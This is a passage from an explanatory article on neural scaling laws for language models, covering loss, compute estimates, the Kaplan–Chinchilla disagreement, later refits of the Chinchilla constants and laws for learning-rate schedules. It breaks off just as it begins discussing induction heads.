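# Neural scaling laws: why their exact form keeps changing and what they reveal about the causes of AI progress

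## What is a neural scaling law?

A neural scaling law is an equation that relates a neural network's error to the resources used to train it, usually the size of the network and the amount of data and computing power. Researchers find these laws by training many networks, from tiny to large, and fitting a curve to their errors. For language models, the kind of network behind ChatGPT and Claude, the curve is usually a power law, meaning that error falls steadily as the resources grow, but each further improvement takes more resources than the last. Laboratories use the curves to plan a large training run from a set of small ones. *Scaling Laws, Carefully* (Weng, 2026) describes the subject as fundamentally a problem of how to split compute between a bigger model and more data.

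The general pattern is robust, but research groups have fitted different numbers, and sometimes different equations, to quite similar models. Following this disagreement requires some vocabulary, starting with what "error" means here.

### Loss

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the start of a text, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Loss is the average penalty for those predictions, and lower is better.

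*Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". If each word is one token, a model might give "really" a probability of 5% after "I", "like" 20% after "I really", and "chocolate" 2% after "I really like" (these percentages are invented). The penalty for each token is the negative natural logarithm of its probability, which comes to 3.00, 1.61 and 3.91. The average, 2.84, is the model's loss on the sentence. A model that gave every correct token a probability of 100% would have a loss of zero. Halving the probability of the correct token always adds 0.69 to the penalty, whether from 80% to 40% or from 2% to 1%.

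The full name of this quantity is cross-entropy loss, and it is measured in nats. It is also called log-perplexity, because perplexity is its exponential. A loss of 2.84 is a perplexity of about 17, which means the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among 17 equally likely tokens. The two numbers carry the same information, and *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) treats them as equivalent when reporting OpenAI's progress.

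### Parameters, tokens and compute

Papers on scaling laws usually use N for the number of parameters, which are the numbers inside the network that training adjusts. D is the number of tokens the model trains on. C is compute, the number of arithmetic operations in the training run, measured in floating-point operations (FLOPs).

C follows from N and D, at least roughly. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, counted the operations in a transformer, the architecture of nearly all large language models. Each parameter takes part in about one multiplication and one addition for every token, so processing a token costs about 2N operations. Training then runs backwards through the network to work out how each parameter should change, which costs about twice as much again, or 4N. That makes 6N per token, and for the whole run:

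C ≈ 6ND

The count leaves out some computation that grows with the length of the text the model reads at once, but this computation is a small share of the total in wide networks. The count also assumes a dense model, which uses all of its parameters on every token.

C measures arithmetic, not money, time or electricity. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Scaling Laws in AI* (Lu, 2026) calls it "logical compute" because it is the work that the model's design implies, regardless of how efficiently the chips carry it out. A faster chip performs a given C in less time but does not change the resulting loss.

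### Why the lines are straight

A power law has the form y = k/x^p. The multiplier k is the coefficient and the power p is the exponent. Taking logarithms of both sides gives

log y = log k − p log x

which is the equation of a straight line in log x and log y. This is why scaling plots put both axes on a logarithmic scale, where every step along an axis is a multiplication by ten. The exponent sets the slope of the line. The coefficient sets its height.

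A power law gives the same proportional improvement for every doubling. Kaplan and colleagues found an exponent of 0.076 for loss against parameters, so doubling the number of parameters multiplied the loss by 2^−0.076, or 0.95. Going from one million parameters to two million cuts the loss by 5%, and so does going from one billion to two billion. Returns diminish here only in the sense that the second 5% cut takes a thousand times as many extra parameters.

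### From Baidu to Chinchilla

*Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically* (Hestness, Narang and colleagues, 2017) found that error fell as a power of the amount of training data in translation, language modeling, image classification and speech recognition. The group, at Baidu, cut training sets into subsets, each about twice the size of the one before, and searched for the best model at every size. The work took roughly 50 years of processor time. The exponents lay between 0.07 and 0.35, where most earlier theory had predicted 0.5 or 1. Better architectures reduced the error but did not increase the exponent. The paper also describes limits to the power law at both ends. Models with very little data do no better than guessing, and with enough data the error should level off at a minimum that no model can beat.

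Kaplan and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, brought the method to transformers in 2020. They trained models of up to 1.5 billion parameters and fitted separate power laws for parameters, data and compute, some spanning more than seven orders of magnitude. They concluded that most extra compute should go into larger models. Developers followed this approach, and GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters but was trained on only 300 billion tokens.

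Two years later, in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) used over 400 training runs at DeepMind to reach a different conclusion, that parameters and tokens should grow in equal proportion. They tested it by training Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. This took the same compute as DeepMind's earlier Gopher, which was four times as large but was trained on about a quarter as much text. Chinchilla did better than Gopher on nearly every task. On MMLU, a set of exam-like questions in 57 subjects, it scored 67.6% and Gopher scored 60.0%.

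### The standard equation

Hoffmann and colleagues also wrote down the equation that has since become the usual starting point:

L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

L is the loss at the end of training. E is the irreducible loss, the value L approaches with unlimited parameters and data. Some loss should always remain because text is not fully predictable. After "I really like", the next word could be "chocolate" or "trains", and more training can't make that choice predictable. Researchers estimate E from the fitted curve, as the level the loss seems to be approaching, rather than measuring it directly.

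The term A/N^a is the penalty for having a finite model. Even with perfect training, a network of N parameters predicts text less well than an ideal predictor would. The term B/D^b is the penalty for finite training, because the model has seen only D tokens and taken a limited number of steps. The exponents a and b set how fast each penalty shrinks, and the coefficients A and B set how large the penalties are to begin with. The size of A tells us little, since it is the penalty for a model with a single parameter. Kaplan and colleagues similarly noted that the constants in their own equations depend on how the text is cut into tokens and so lack "a fundamental meaning".

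Adding the two penalties together assumes that they are independent, so more data, for example, never reduces the penalty for a small model. If one penalty stays fixed while the other shrinks, the fixed one eventually makes up most of the remaining gap above the floor.

### Splitting a fixed budget

A laboratory with a budget of C operations can train a large model on few tokens or a small model on many. The compute-optimal split is the one with the lowest loss, and the standard equation is enough to find it.

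Since C = 6ND, choosing N also fixes D, at C/(6N). Put that into the equation and the loss depends on N alone. It is high when N is tiny, because the model-size term is large, and high again when N is huge, because few tokens are left and the data term is large. At the bottom of the valley the derivative is zero, which works out as

aA/N^a = bB/D^b

In words, one percent more parameters would reduce the loss by exactly as much as one percent more tokens. If that were not so, the laboratory could move some compute from one to the other and do better. Combining this condition with ND = C/6 gives

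N = G × (C/6)^(b/(a+b))

D = (1/G) × (C/6)^(a/(a+b))

where G = (aA/bB)^(1/(a+b)). If a and b are equal, both powers are one half, and a hundredfold budget calls for ten times the parameters and ten times the tokens. If a is larger than b, the model-size penalty shrinks faster than the data penalty, and tokens should grow faster than parameters.

Putting these values of N and D back into the standard equation makes both penalties fall as the same power of C. The result is a law in compute alone, which Lu derives in the same way:

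L = E + K/C^p, with p = ab/(a+b)

K is a constant built from A, B, a and b. The exponent p is always smaller than both a and b because the budget must support two kinds of growth. Only the part of the loss above the floor, L − E, follows a power law here, so plotting it against C on logarithmic axes gives a straight line. The curve for L itself flattens as it nears E.

### A worked example

Hoffmann and colleagues reported E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, a = 0.34 and b = 0.28. For Chinchilla, N is 70 billion and D is 1.4 trillion, so C is about 5.9 × 10^23 FLOP. The model-size term is 406.4 / (70 billion)^0.34, or about 0.08, and the data term is about 0.16. Adding the floor of 1.69 gives a loss of about 1.94, a perplexity of roughly 7. A larger model and more data could lower that loss by at most about 0.25.

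| Parameters | Tokens | Compute | Model-size term | Data term | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 1× | 0.083 | 0.163 | 1.937 |
| 140 billion | 1.4 trillion | 2× | 0.066 | 0.163 | 1.919 |
| 70 billion | 2.8 trillion | 2× | 0.083 | 0.134 | 1.908 |
| 140 billion | 2.8 trillion | 4× | 0.066 | 0.134 | 1.890 |

Doubling the parameters takes as much compute as doubling the tokens, but doubling the tokens lowers the loss more. So by these constants Chinchilla was not compute-optimal, even though it was supposed to demonstrate the optimum. The best split of its compute budget under the formula would have been about 32 billion parameters and 3.0 trillion tokens. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, traced the mismatch to rounding and to a fitting procedure that had stopped too early. Their fit gives about 20 tokens per parameter, which is the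 ratio Chinchilla used.

The mistake would have changed the loss very little. At 32 billion parameters and 3.0 trillion tokens, the equation gives a loss of 1.930, compared with 1.937 for the real Chinchilla. Loss varies so little near the minimum that a model less than half the size can perform almost equally well. This is convenient for engineers, but it makes the minimum hard to locate precisely from noisy measurements.

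For compute, the exponent p is 0.34 × 0.28/0.62, or about 0.154. Doubling the budget and splitting it well removes about 10% of the loss above the floor. Ten times the budget removes about 30%. Halving the loss above the floor takes about 90 times the budget, and halving it again takes another factor of 90.

### Pre-training, reinforcement learning and use

Everything so far describes pre-training, the first and broadest stage of building a model, in which it learns to predict text. Developers then train the model further, partly with reinforcement learning (RL), which rewards it for successful outputs such as a correct answer or a program that runs. Using the model also takes compute, called inference compute, which grows when the model reasons at length or makes several attempts at a problem.

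Raschka says that, roughly, pre-training gives the model knowledge, later training lets it access that knowledge, and the software around the model lets it apply it. Pachocki similarly holds that most other techniques harness an intelligence that comes from training a good predictor. However, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, points out that the pre-training loss can forecast how strong a model will be after pre-training but does not depend on RL, the stage that teaches it to solve science problems and write code. 6ND also excludes both RL compute and inference compute.

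How much a model will be used also affects which model is worth building. Producing a token takes about 2N operations, so a model half the size needs about half as much compute to run. "Compute-optimal" ignores the compute used to run the model, and many developers deliberately train small models far past the optimal point. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, lists about 1.7 training tokens per parameter for GPT-3, 20 for Chinchilla and about 1,875 for the 8-billion-parameter version of Meta's LLaMA-3.

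### Coefficients, exponents and functional form

Researchers fit a scaling law for a fixed recipe, which consists of the architecture, data mix, optimizer (the procedure that adjusts the parameters), training schedule and evaluation method. Changing the recipe may change the law, and the consequences depend on which part of the law changes.

A change in the coefficients shifts the line up or down on logarithmic axes without changing its slope, as Hestness and colleagues saw when they tried better architectures. Such a shift is equivalent to multiplying compute by the same factor at every scale. With p at 0.154, a recipe that lowers K by 10% helps as much as doubling the compute budget.

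The exponents can change, which changes the slope of the line. This makes little difference near the point where the old and new lines cross, but the gap grows further out. Suppose p rose from 0.154 to 0.17. Ten times the compute would then give the same improvement as about 13 times under the old law, and a thousand times the same as about 2,100. A slightly wrong exponent can therefore be hard to notice in small experiments but make a long extrapolation badly wrong.

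The functional form can also change, so that no choice of constants makes the old equation fit. The laws of 2020 and 2022 differ in this way. Kaplan and colleagues fitted power laws with no floor, though they noted that the curve must flatten eventually. Hoffmann and colleagues included a floor. A floorless power law can be tuned to match the level and slope of the 2022 law at Chinchilla's compute budget. With ten times the compute, the 2022 law gives a loss of 1.86 and the floorless law gives 1.85, which would be hard to tell apart in practice. With a thousand times the compute, the 2022 law gives 1.77, while the floorless law has reached the supposed minimum of 1.69 and is still falling.

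In real data, a change of form can look like a change of exponent. Hoffmann and colleagues fitted separate straight lines to the small, middle and large runs along their frontier of lowest loss for each compute budget, and the three lines had different slopes. One could report three exponents, or conclude that the frontier is a curve and that a single power law only approximates it.

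## Why have careful studies fitted different laws to similar models?

The best-known disagreement over scaling laws is about how to divide additional compute between model size and training data. In 2020 Kaplan and colleagues found that the compute-optimal number of parameters grows with compute, C, as about C^0.73, but in 2022 Hoffmann and colleagues found about C^0.50. With 1,000 times more compute, the optimal model under the 2020 law is about 155 times larger and trained on about 6 times as many tokens, while under the 2022 law both increase about 32 times. The exponent on C, called the size exponent, equals b/(a+b) in the standard equation, so an error in either a or b changes it.

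Hoffmann and colleagues compared the two recommendations at a budget of 10^21 FLOP by training a model of 4.74 billion parameters, close to the 2020 optimum, and one of 2.80 billion, close to their own. The smaller model finished with the lower loss. Together with Chinchilla's success, this was good evidence for following their law, but it did not explain why the 2020 study had reached a different result.

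### The learning-rate explanation

The learning rate sets how far each training step moves the parameters. Developers usually raise it from near zero at the start of training and then lower it gradually (decay). Kaplan and colleagues used the same schedule for every run, with a decay lasting about 130 billion tokens. After 10 billion tokens on that schedule, the learning rate is still high and the loss is worse than in a run planned for 10 billion. Hoffmann and colleagues argued that this made short runs look less useful than they were, and so contributed to the advice to favor larger models.

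They showed that a schedule of the wrong length raises the loss, but not that it changes the size exponent. If it affected every run equally, it would change only a coefficient. Two studies tested this in 2024, and both found that the schedule mismatch has little effect on the exponent.

Hoffmann and colleagues also pointed out a difference in model size, which turned out to matter more. Many of the 2020 models had fewer than 100 million parameters, while most of Hoffmann's had more than 500 million.

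### The missing embedding parameters

A language model stores a list of numbers, called an embedding, for every token in its vocabulary. Vocabularies have tens of thousands of tokens, so embeddings can make up most of a small model's parameters. Kaplan and colleagues left embeddings out of both N and C, while Hoffmann and colleagues included them. In *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, Pearce and Song (2024) worked out what Hoffmann and colleagues would have found if they had counted the way Kaplan and colleagues did.

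They first needed to relate the two counts. If a network gets deeper in proportion to its width, its other parameters grow as the cube of the width, but its embeddings grow only in proportion to the width. The embeddings therefore grow as the cube root of the rest. Fitting this to the models in the 2022 study gave

total parameters = N + 47,491 × N^(1/3)

where N leaves out the embeddings. By this formula, embeddings are about 83% of the total when N is one million, half when N is ten million, and under 4% when N is 1.5 billion.

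In the smallest models nearly all the parameters are embeddings, so the total grows only as N^(1/3), and the model-size penalty falls with exponent a/3 instead of a. With a = 0.348 and b = 0.366, replacing a with a/3 in b/(a+b) raises the size exponent from 0.51 to 0.76. The size exponent is even higher for somewhat larger models, close to 1 at around two million parameters, and falls back toward 0.51 only as the embeddings become negligible. So if the 2022 law is right, the relationship in the 2020 units is a curve, and the slope of a straight line fitted to it depends on which models are trained.

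Pearce and Song simulated 20 models across the 2020 range of sizes, from 790 parameters to 1.58 billion, using the 2022 law to generate their losses. A power law fitted to the results had a size exponent of 0.74 or 0.78, depending on which published constants they used. Getting an exponent this high required both leaving some parameters out of the count and including small models. The two counts are nearly equal in large models, and counting all parameters should give an exponent of about 0.5 even for tiny models.

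To check this, they trained five models with between 0.8 million and 4.6 million parameters. The same training runs gave an exponent of 0.49 when embedding parameters were counted and 0.74 when they weren't. With the best learning rate for each model, the exponent stayed between 0.46 and 0.49 whether they used no decay, one decay schedule per model size, or six. With a single learning rate for all models, it rose to 0.58. The models were extremely small and read only 16 tokens at a time, so the experiment supports the effect of counting embeddings, which follows from arithmetic, better than it supports the claim that every decay schedule is harmless.

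The same analysis explains most of another discrepancy. In the 2020 study, loss falls as C^−0.057, while in the 2022 equation, loss above the floor falls as C^−0.155 or C^−0.178, again depending on the constants. When Pearce and Song measured their simulated models as the 2020 study did and fitted a law with no floor, they got an exponent between −0.066 and −0.069.

Some counting errors do less harm. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025) found that the parameter counts in the 2022 paper don't match the usual formula for its architectures. The counts differ by up to 15.2%, but the optimum stays near 20 tokens per parameter with either set. They then deliberately introduced larger errors. Multiplying every count by the same number changed the coefficient A but barely changed the exponent a. Adding the same number to every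 count had a larger effect on a, because 40 million extra parameters would almost double the smallest model but hardly affect a model of 16 billion. The exponent was 0.20 when they subtracted about 40 million from every count and 0.48 when they added about 40 million.

The counting problem persists. *Compute-Optimal Scaling Laws for Spiking Language Models*, a 2026 paper on networks that pass signals as discrete pulses, compares three ways of counting parameters. With the 2020 count, two fitting methods give similar size exponents, 0.748 and 0.745, but both estimates could still share a bias from the way parameters were counted.

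### Retracing the 2020 study

In *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024) reproduced the 2020 result, then changed the procedure one piece at a time until they reached the 2022 result. They did over 900 training runs, using 16 model sizes from 5 million to 901 million parameters and two sets of web text, OpenWebText2 and RefinedWeb.

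| Procedure | Size exponent, OpenWebText2 | Size exponent, RefinedWeb | Model growth for 1,000× compute (RefinedWeb) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reproduction of the 2020 study | 0.86 | 0.84 | 320× |
| Count the last layer | 0.70 | 0.71 | 131× |
| Also shorten the warmup | 0.60 | 0.60 | 64× |
| Also match the decay to each run | 0.57 | 0.57 | 52× |
| Tune the optimizer for each size, with no decay | 0.52 | 0.50 | 31× |

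The last layer turns the network's internal state into a score for every token in the vocabulary. It is as large as the embedding table, which some models reuse for this layer. Looking up an embedding takes almost no arithmetic, but the last layer needs a full matrix multiplication for every token. Leaving it out made compute estimates too low by about 10% in the largest models and about 90% in the smallest. This is essentially the mistake that Pearce and Song identified, and both studies found it to be the largest single cause of the difference between the laws.

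The 2020 study used a warmup of 3,000 steps, or about 1.57 billion tokens, for models of every size. Small models on small budgets should have finished training by then or soon after, but they had to train past their ideal stopping point to get out of the warmup. This made small budgets seem to need more data than they did, so the amount of data needed appeared to grow slowly with compute, and model size appeared to grow fast. Porian and colleagues instead set the warmup to one token per parameter.

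The third correction, fixing the decay that Hoffmann and colleagues had blamed, moved the exponent from 0.60 to 0.57. In the final experiment, Porian and colleagues removed decay altogether, and the exponent still came out at about 0.5. They found that decay lowers the loss but isn't needed to get the 2022 exponent.

The last source of disagreement was the optimizer settings. The 2020 study processed about half a million tokens between parameter updates, a number known as the batch size. With batches that large, a small model trained on a small compute budget gets only a few hundred updates. Porian and colleagues chose the batch size, the learning rate and one other optimizer setting separately for each model size, which closed most of the remaining gap. At Chinchilla's compute budget, their law predicts an optimal model size within 15% of Chinchilla's.

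These problems all affected the smallest runs most. Shortening the warmup and tuning the optimizer each lowered the loss of the smallest runs by as much as 0.5 nats, but made little difference to the largest. An error that is larger for small runs changes the slope of the fitted line as well as its height.

The table is only a rough guide to how much each cause mattered, because most of the corrections are cumulative and their apparent sizes may depend on their order. The 2020 study also has two size exponents, a raw value of 0.88 and the better-known 0.73, which Kaplan and colleagues got by adjusting for the large batches afterwards. Porian and colleagues started from the raw value. When they kept their tuned optimizer and put back only the old count and the old warmup, they got 0.72, close to the adjusted value. Pearce and Song got 0.74 from the count alone, so the two later studies still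 disagree somewhat about how much each cause contributed.

Porian and colleagues tuned the optimizer on models trained for 20 tokens per parameter, the ratio found in 2022, which could have biased their results toward that ratio. They checked their tuning results for this bias and estimated that it was small. Architecture seems unlikely to explain the different laws, since Porian and colleagues reproduced the steep 2020 exponent with a much more modern design.

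### Errors in the Chinchilla fit

The 2022 study also had problems, though they affected only one of its three methods. Hoffmann and colleagues first trained models of fixed sizes for different lengths of time and noted which had the lowest loss at each amount of compute. This gave a size exponent of 0.50. They then fixed nine compute budgets and found the best model size for each, which gave 0.49. Finally, they fitted the standard equation to all the losses together and got 0.46.

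Besiroglu and colleagues tried to replicate this last fit. They had no access to the original losses, so they recovered them from a figure in the paper that shows each training run as a colored dot. They converted the figure to a format that stores each dot's position and color as text. The position gave them the model's size and compute, and matching the color to the printed scale gave them the loss. The scale has only 256 shades, which limits the accuracy of the losses to about 0.01. They recovered 245 runs and excluded five of them that had unusually high losses and very little data for the model's size.

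| Constant | Original fit | Refit | Standard error of refit |
|---|---|---|---|
| E, the floor | 1.69 | 1.82 | 0.03 |
| A | 406 | 482 | 125 |
| a, for parameters | 0.339 | 0.348 | 0.02 |
| B | 411 | 2,085 | 1,293 |
| b, for data | 0.285 | 0.366 | 0.02 |
| Size exponent | 0.454 | 0.513 | 0.02 |

The printed paper rounds b to 0.28. Because b is the exponent on a very large number, this small change raises the data penalty by about 13% at 100 billion tokens.

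The refit brings the size exponent into line with the other two methods. It also shows that the standard equation can divide nearly the same loss in very different ways. At 100 billion tokens, the unrounded original constants give a data penalty of 0.30 and the new ones give 0.20, but the new floor is 0.12 higher, so the totals almost agree. This changes the estimate of how much improvement is left. The printed constants put Chinchilla about 0.25 above the floor, while the refitted ones put it only about 0.16 above.

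The original confidence interval looked most suspicious. Hoffmann and colleagues reported that the size exponent from this fit lay between 0.454 and 0.455. Besiroglu and colleagues calculated an interval about 50 times as wide. Uncertainty shrinks with the square root of the number of runs, so an interval as narrow as the original would take about 600,000 runs, 2,500 times as many as Besiroglu and colleagues had, whereas the 2022 study had between 400 and 500.

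One of its lead authors later confirmed the cause. The fitting program averaged the errors over all runs instead of adding them up. This made the quantity it was minimizing so small that the program stopped soon after it started. To estimate the uncertainty, the group had repeated the fit on many random samples of the runs. Each repetition stopped close to where it began, so they all gave nearly the same answer.

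Even a correct fit leaves the optimal ratio of tokens to parameters uncertain. For budgets of 10^26 FLOP or more, Besiroglu and colleagues found that 4 to 40 tokens per parameter was consistent with their results. Some of the constants also depend heavily on a few unusual runs. Putting the five excluded runs back raises b to 0.45 and B to about 12,500, with a standard error several times larger than B, but leaves the size exponent at 0.51.

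### Choices in fitting the curve

Errors like these are hard to catch because few groups publish what others need to replicate their work. *(Mis)Fitting* (Li, Kudugunta and Zettlemoyer, 2025) surveyed 51 papers on scaling. Only 28 described how they had fitted the curve, 19 came with analysis code, and 17 came with the measured scores or the trained models.

Li and colleagues then refitted laws to three sets of runs while changing one choice at a time. Several choices turned out to matter a great deal:

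- **Starting point.** A fitting program begins from guessed constants and improves them step by step. On the recovered Chinchilla data, starting from the published 2022 constants led back to almost the same constants, although a search from 4,500 starting points found a better fit. A replication that starts from the published answer can therefore seem to confirm it.
- **Range of runs.** When they kept only runs with at most 18 tokens per parameter, the predicted optimum for large budgets was below 18. When they kept only runs with at least 22, it was above 22.
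- **Equation.** The equation from the 2020 paper kept recommending a single token of training data, whatever else they changed.

By contrast, using 6ND in place of an exact count of operations made no visible difference.

The range of runs matters because a study that always uses the same ratio of tokens to parameters changes both together, and so has trouble separating their effects. *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation* (2026) reports that, when fitted to runs at a single ratio, the 2022 equation explained an average of 78% of the variation in loss at other ratios, and the 2020 equation explained 50%.

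One feature of the 2020 equation may still be worth keeping, though. The equation does not simply add the two penalties together, so the benefit of more data depends on the size of the model. *Skaling* (2026) combines this feature with the exponents of the 2022 equation. On one large set of runs, the combined equation explained 99.8% of the variation and the 2022 equation explained 99.5%. But the combined equation's error in predicting larger models was only about a third as big, so a nearly perfect fit is weak evidence that an equation has the right form.

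### Do good recipes have different exponents?

Pearce and Song got exponents of both 0.49 and 0.74 from the same five models, and Besiroglu and colleagues revised the 2022 constants using the original losses. Neither correction required new training runs, so the embedding count, the rounding and the program that stopped early were errors of measurement rather than faults in the models.

The warmup and the batch size are different, because Porian and colleagues had to train new models to correct them. Models trained with the 2020 recipe do follow a steeper law over that range of budgets. The law therefore depends on the recipe, but in an uninteresting way, since the difference comes from training small models badly. At larger budgets, a warmup of 1.57 billion tokens is a small part of training, so the effect should disappear.

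A difference in exponents between two good recipes would matter more, because the better recipe's advantage would keep growing with scale. Two studies from 2026 found large shifts in the exponent, but neither tested large language models.

*On the Optimizer Dependence of Neural Scaling Laws* (Ramani and Jain, 2026) uses a random-feature model, a simplified network in which only the last layer learns. The model's inputs vary a lot in a few directions and only slightly in many others. Ordinary gradient descent learns the high-variation directions quickly and the low-variation ones very slowly. More advanced optimizers rescale each step to learn the low-variation directions faster.

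With inputs meant to resemble natural language, the error fell as model size grew, with an exponent of 0.118 under gradient descent and 0.314 under the strongest optimizer. (This exponent corresponds to *a* in the standard equation, not to the size exponent.) Doubling the model cut the error by about 8% and 20%, respectively. Nobody trains language models with plain gradient descent, so it is fairer to compare the stand-ins for AdamW and Muon. The exponent was 0.163 for AdamW's stand-in, which represents the long-standing default, and 0.308 for that of Muon, a newer optimizer. When the inputs varied more evenly across directions, the optimizers differed much less.

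Part of the gap in this comparison may come from unfinished training, because gradient descent stopped after 2,000 steps while the strongest optimizer solved the problem exactly. Ramani and Jain argue that more than speed is involved. However, the experiments on real language models that they cite do not show the advantage growing with scale. In one, the newer optimizers reduced compute by a steady factor of about 1.4 between 190 million and 1.4 billion parameters, as a change of coefficient would. In another, the factor shrank to about 1.1 by 1.2 billion parameters.

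The other study comes from particle physics. In *Towards Engineering Scaling Laws with Pretraining Data Composition*, Uslu, Whiteson and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers to identify what kind of particle had produced a jet, the spray of debris from a high-energy collision. They pre-trained each model on about 25.6 million simulated jets, changing only the mix of jet types, and then trained it further on the identification task.

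Without pre-training, the size exponent was 0.517, and pre-training only on ordinary jets from quarks and gluons left it at 0.526. Adding jets from the decay of hypothetical heavy particles lowered it to between 0.224 and 0.283, depending on which decays were included. At 0.224, the best model size grows only about 5 times when compute grows a thousandfold, compared with about 36 times without pre-training. The amount of pre-training was the same each time, so the mix of jets must be responsible. But the added jets were both more varied and more like those in the final task, and the experiment cannot separate the effects of these two differences. The exponents also describe how to divide compute in the later stage of training, with models of at most 10.5 million parameters.

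For language models, the evidence on how data affects the size exponent is weaker and partly contradictory. Hoffmann and colleagues got an exponent of 0.49 on their main dataset, with an interval from 0.46 to 0.53. The same analysis gave 0.50 on a different collection of web text and 0.53 on computer code, which is at the edge of that interval. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported 0.578 on OpenWebText2 and attributed the higher value to the quality of the text. Porian and colleagues got 0.52 on the same dataset. They suspect that DeepSeek's models saw some of the text more than once, since the dataset has only about 30 billion tokens, but they did not test this.

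## Does one law hold from the start of a training run to its end?

Most of the fits compared so far use only the final loss of each training run. The standard equation describes the end-point curve, which joins the final losses of many runs, each planned for its own length. A run curve, which plots one model's loss at every step of its training, looks a lot like a scaling law but is a different curve.

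### Run curves and end-point curves

The schedule mismatch in the 2020 study came from treating the loss curve within a single run as the same as the curve through the final losses of separate runs. Partway through a long run, the learning rate is still high, so the loss is usually above that of a shorter run planned to end at that point. The long run's loss drops to the curve of final losses in its last stretch, when the learning rate comes down.

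The run curve is therefore too high in the middle and too steep near the end. A power law fitted to the last part of a single run would overestimate the benefit of more data.

The mistake is tempting because every training run already produces losses along the way. Hoffmann and colleagues did take losses from run curves in the first of their three methods, but they kept only points from the last 15% of a run. They also found that the loss became clearly worse only when the schedule was more than 25% longer than the run.

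### How the learning rate bends the curve

*Scaling Law with Learning Rate Annealing* (Tissue, Wang and Wang, 2024) compares training to going down a slide while bouncing between its side walls. A high learning rate moves the model along faster but also makes it bounce higher. When the rate falls, the bouncing dies down and the loss drops quickly.

Their law has one term for each effect:

L = L₀ + A/S₁^α − C × S₂

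C is a fitted constant here, not compute. S₁ is the sum of the learning rates over all steps so far, which roughly measures how far the parameters have moved. S₂ measures how much the learning rate has fallen. The loss keeps dropping for a while after each cut, so the law spreads the benefit over later steps. A cut adds its size to S₂ when it happens, λ times its size at the next step, λ² times at the one after, and so on. Tissue and colleagues set λ to 0.999 by hand, so each cut eventually adds about 1,000 times its size. If the learning rate rises, S₂ shrinks and the loss goes up.

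They fitted the law to two runs of a model with 594 million parameters, one with a constant learning rate and one with a cosine schedule, which lowers the rate along a smooth curve. Both lasted 20,000 steps. The result was

L = 2.628 + 0.429/S₁^0.550 − 0.411 × S₂

With these constants they predicted the full loss curves of 60,000-step runs on schedules they had not used in the fit. The average error was about 0.2%, or roughly 0.005 nats. One of the schedules raised the learning rate again several times, which neither of the fitted runs had done.

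Putting three schedules into the fitted equation, all with the same peak learning rate of 0.0002, gives these final losses:

| Schedule | 20,000 steps | 60,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | 2.828 | 2.737 |
| Cosine decay to zero | 2.840 | 2.706 |
| Constant for 80% of the run, then cosine decay to zero | 2.774 | 2.664 |

In the short run the constant rate beats the full cosine schedule, because the model gains more from moving its weights further than from making them bounce less. In the long run the order reverses. The third schedule does best in both cases. At 60,000 steps it has a loss of 2.752 just before the decay begins, and the last 12,000 steps lower the loss by 0.087, when they would have lowered it by only 0.014 without decay. Someone who didn't know the schedule might mistake this drop for a breakthrough late in training.

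In long runs that decay the learning rate to zero, S₂ always ends up near 0.2, so decay lowers the loss by about 0.08 without changing the exponent. A fit to constant-rate runs would put the floor at 2.63, and a fit to cosine runs would put it at about 2.55. Part of the "irreducible" loss in a fit can therefore come from the schedule rather than the text. This agrees with Porian and colleagues' finding that decay lowers the loss but isn't needed to get the 2022 size exponent.

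### Testing the schedule laws

Luo, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *A Multi-Power Law for Loss Curve Prediction Across Learning Rate Schedules*, found a flaw in this account. Under the law of Tissue and colleagues, the benefit of a sudden cut in the learning rate approaches its limit exponentially. In Luo's experiments it kept growing slowly for much longer, more like a power law. They replaced the S₂ term with a sum over all the cuts, in which each cut contributes

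B × (size of the cut) × (1 − (1 + G × S)^−β)

S is the sum of the learning rates since the cut, and G depends on the new rate. The full law has seven fitted constants, compared with four in the earlier one.

Luo and colleagues fitted both laws to the same three runs and tested them on other schedules, including runs three times as long. The average error was 0.0053 nats with the new law and 0.0071 with the old one for models of 400 million parameters, and 0.0038 and 0.0068 for models of 100 million. Repeating a small run with different random seeds changed the loss by about 0.001, so both laws are fairly close to the best accuracy possible.

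They then tested the new law harder by using it to search for the schedule with the lowest predicted final loss. The search produced a schedule that holds the learning rate constant and then lowers it almost to zero, a pattern absent from the runs used to fit the law. Models trained this way reached a final loss more than 0.02 nats lower than those trained with a cosine schedule. The same search with the older law provably leads to a degenerate schedule. A law can be accurate on commonly used schedules and still be a bad guide to designing new ones, because the search will find any region where the law is wrong.

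Laws of this kind take less compute to fit, because every step of a run becomes a data point. Tissue and colleagues estimate that fitting one takes less than 1% of the compute of an end-point fit with the same number of points. This overstates the saving, since neighboring points on one run carry nearly the same information. Luo and colleagues made a more direct comparison by predicting the loss of a 400-million-parameter model after 128,000 steps. Fitting to the full curves of two runs gave less than a third of the error of fitting to six end points, and used about a fifth of the compute.

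The multi-power law's constants still apply to only one training recipe. They change with the batch size, and the law becomes less accurate as the peak learning rate rises. However, its form may have a theoretical basis, because *Functional Scaling Laws in Kernel Regression* (2025) derives a nearly equivalent equation from a simple mathematical model of learning.

### A sudden change inside a smooth curve

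Some bends in the loss curve have causes other than the schedule. The best-studied example involves attention heads, the parts of a transformer that let each token draw on information from earlier tokens. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) followed 34 transformers through training and found that nearly all learned the same technique at about the same point.

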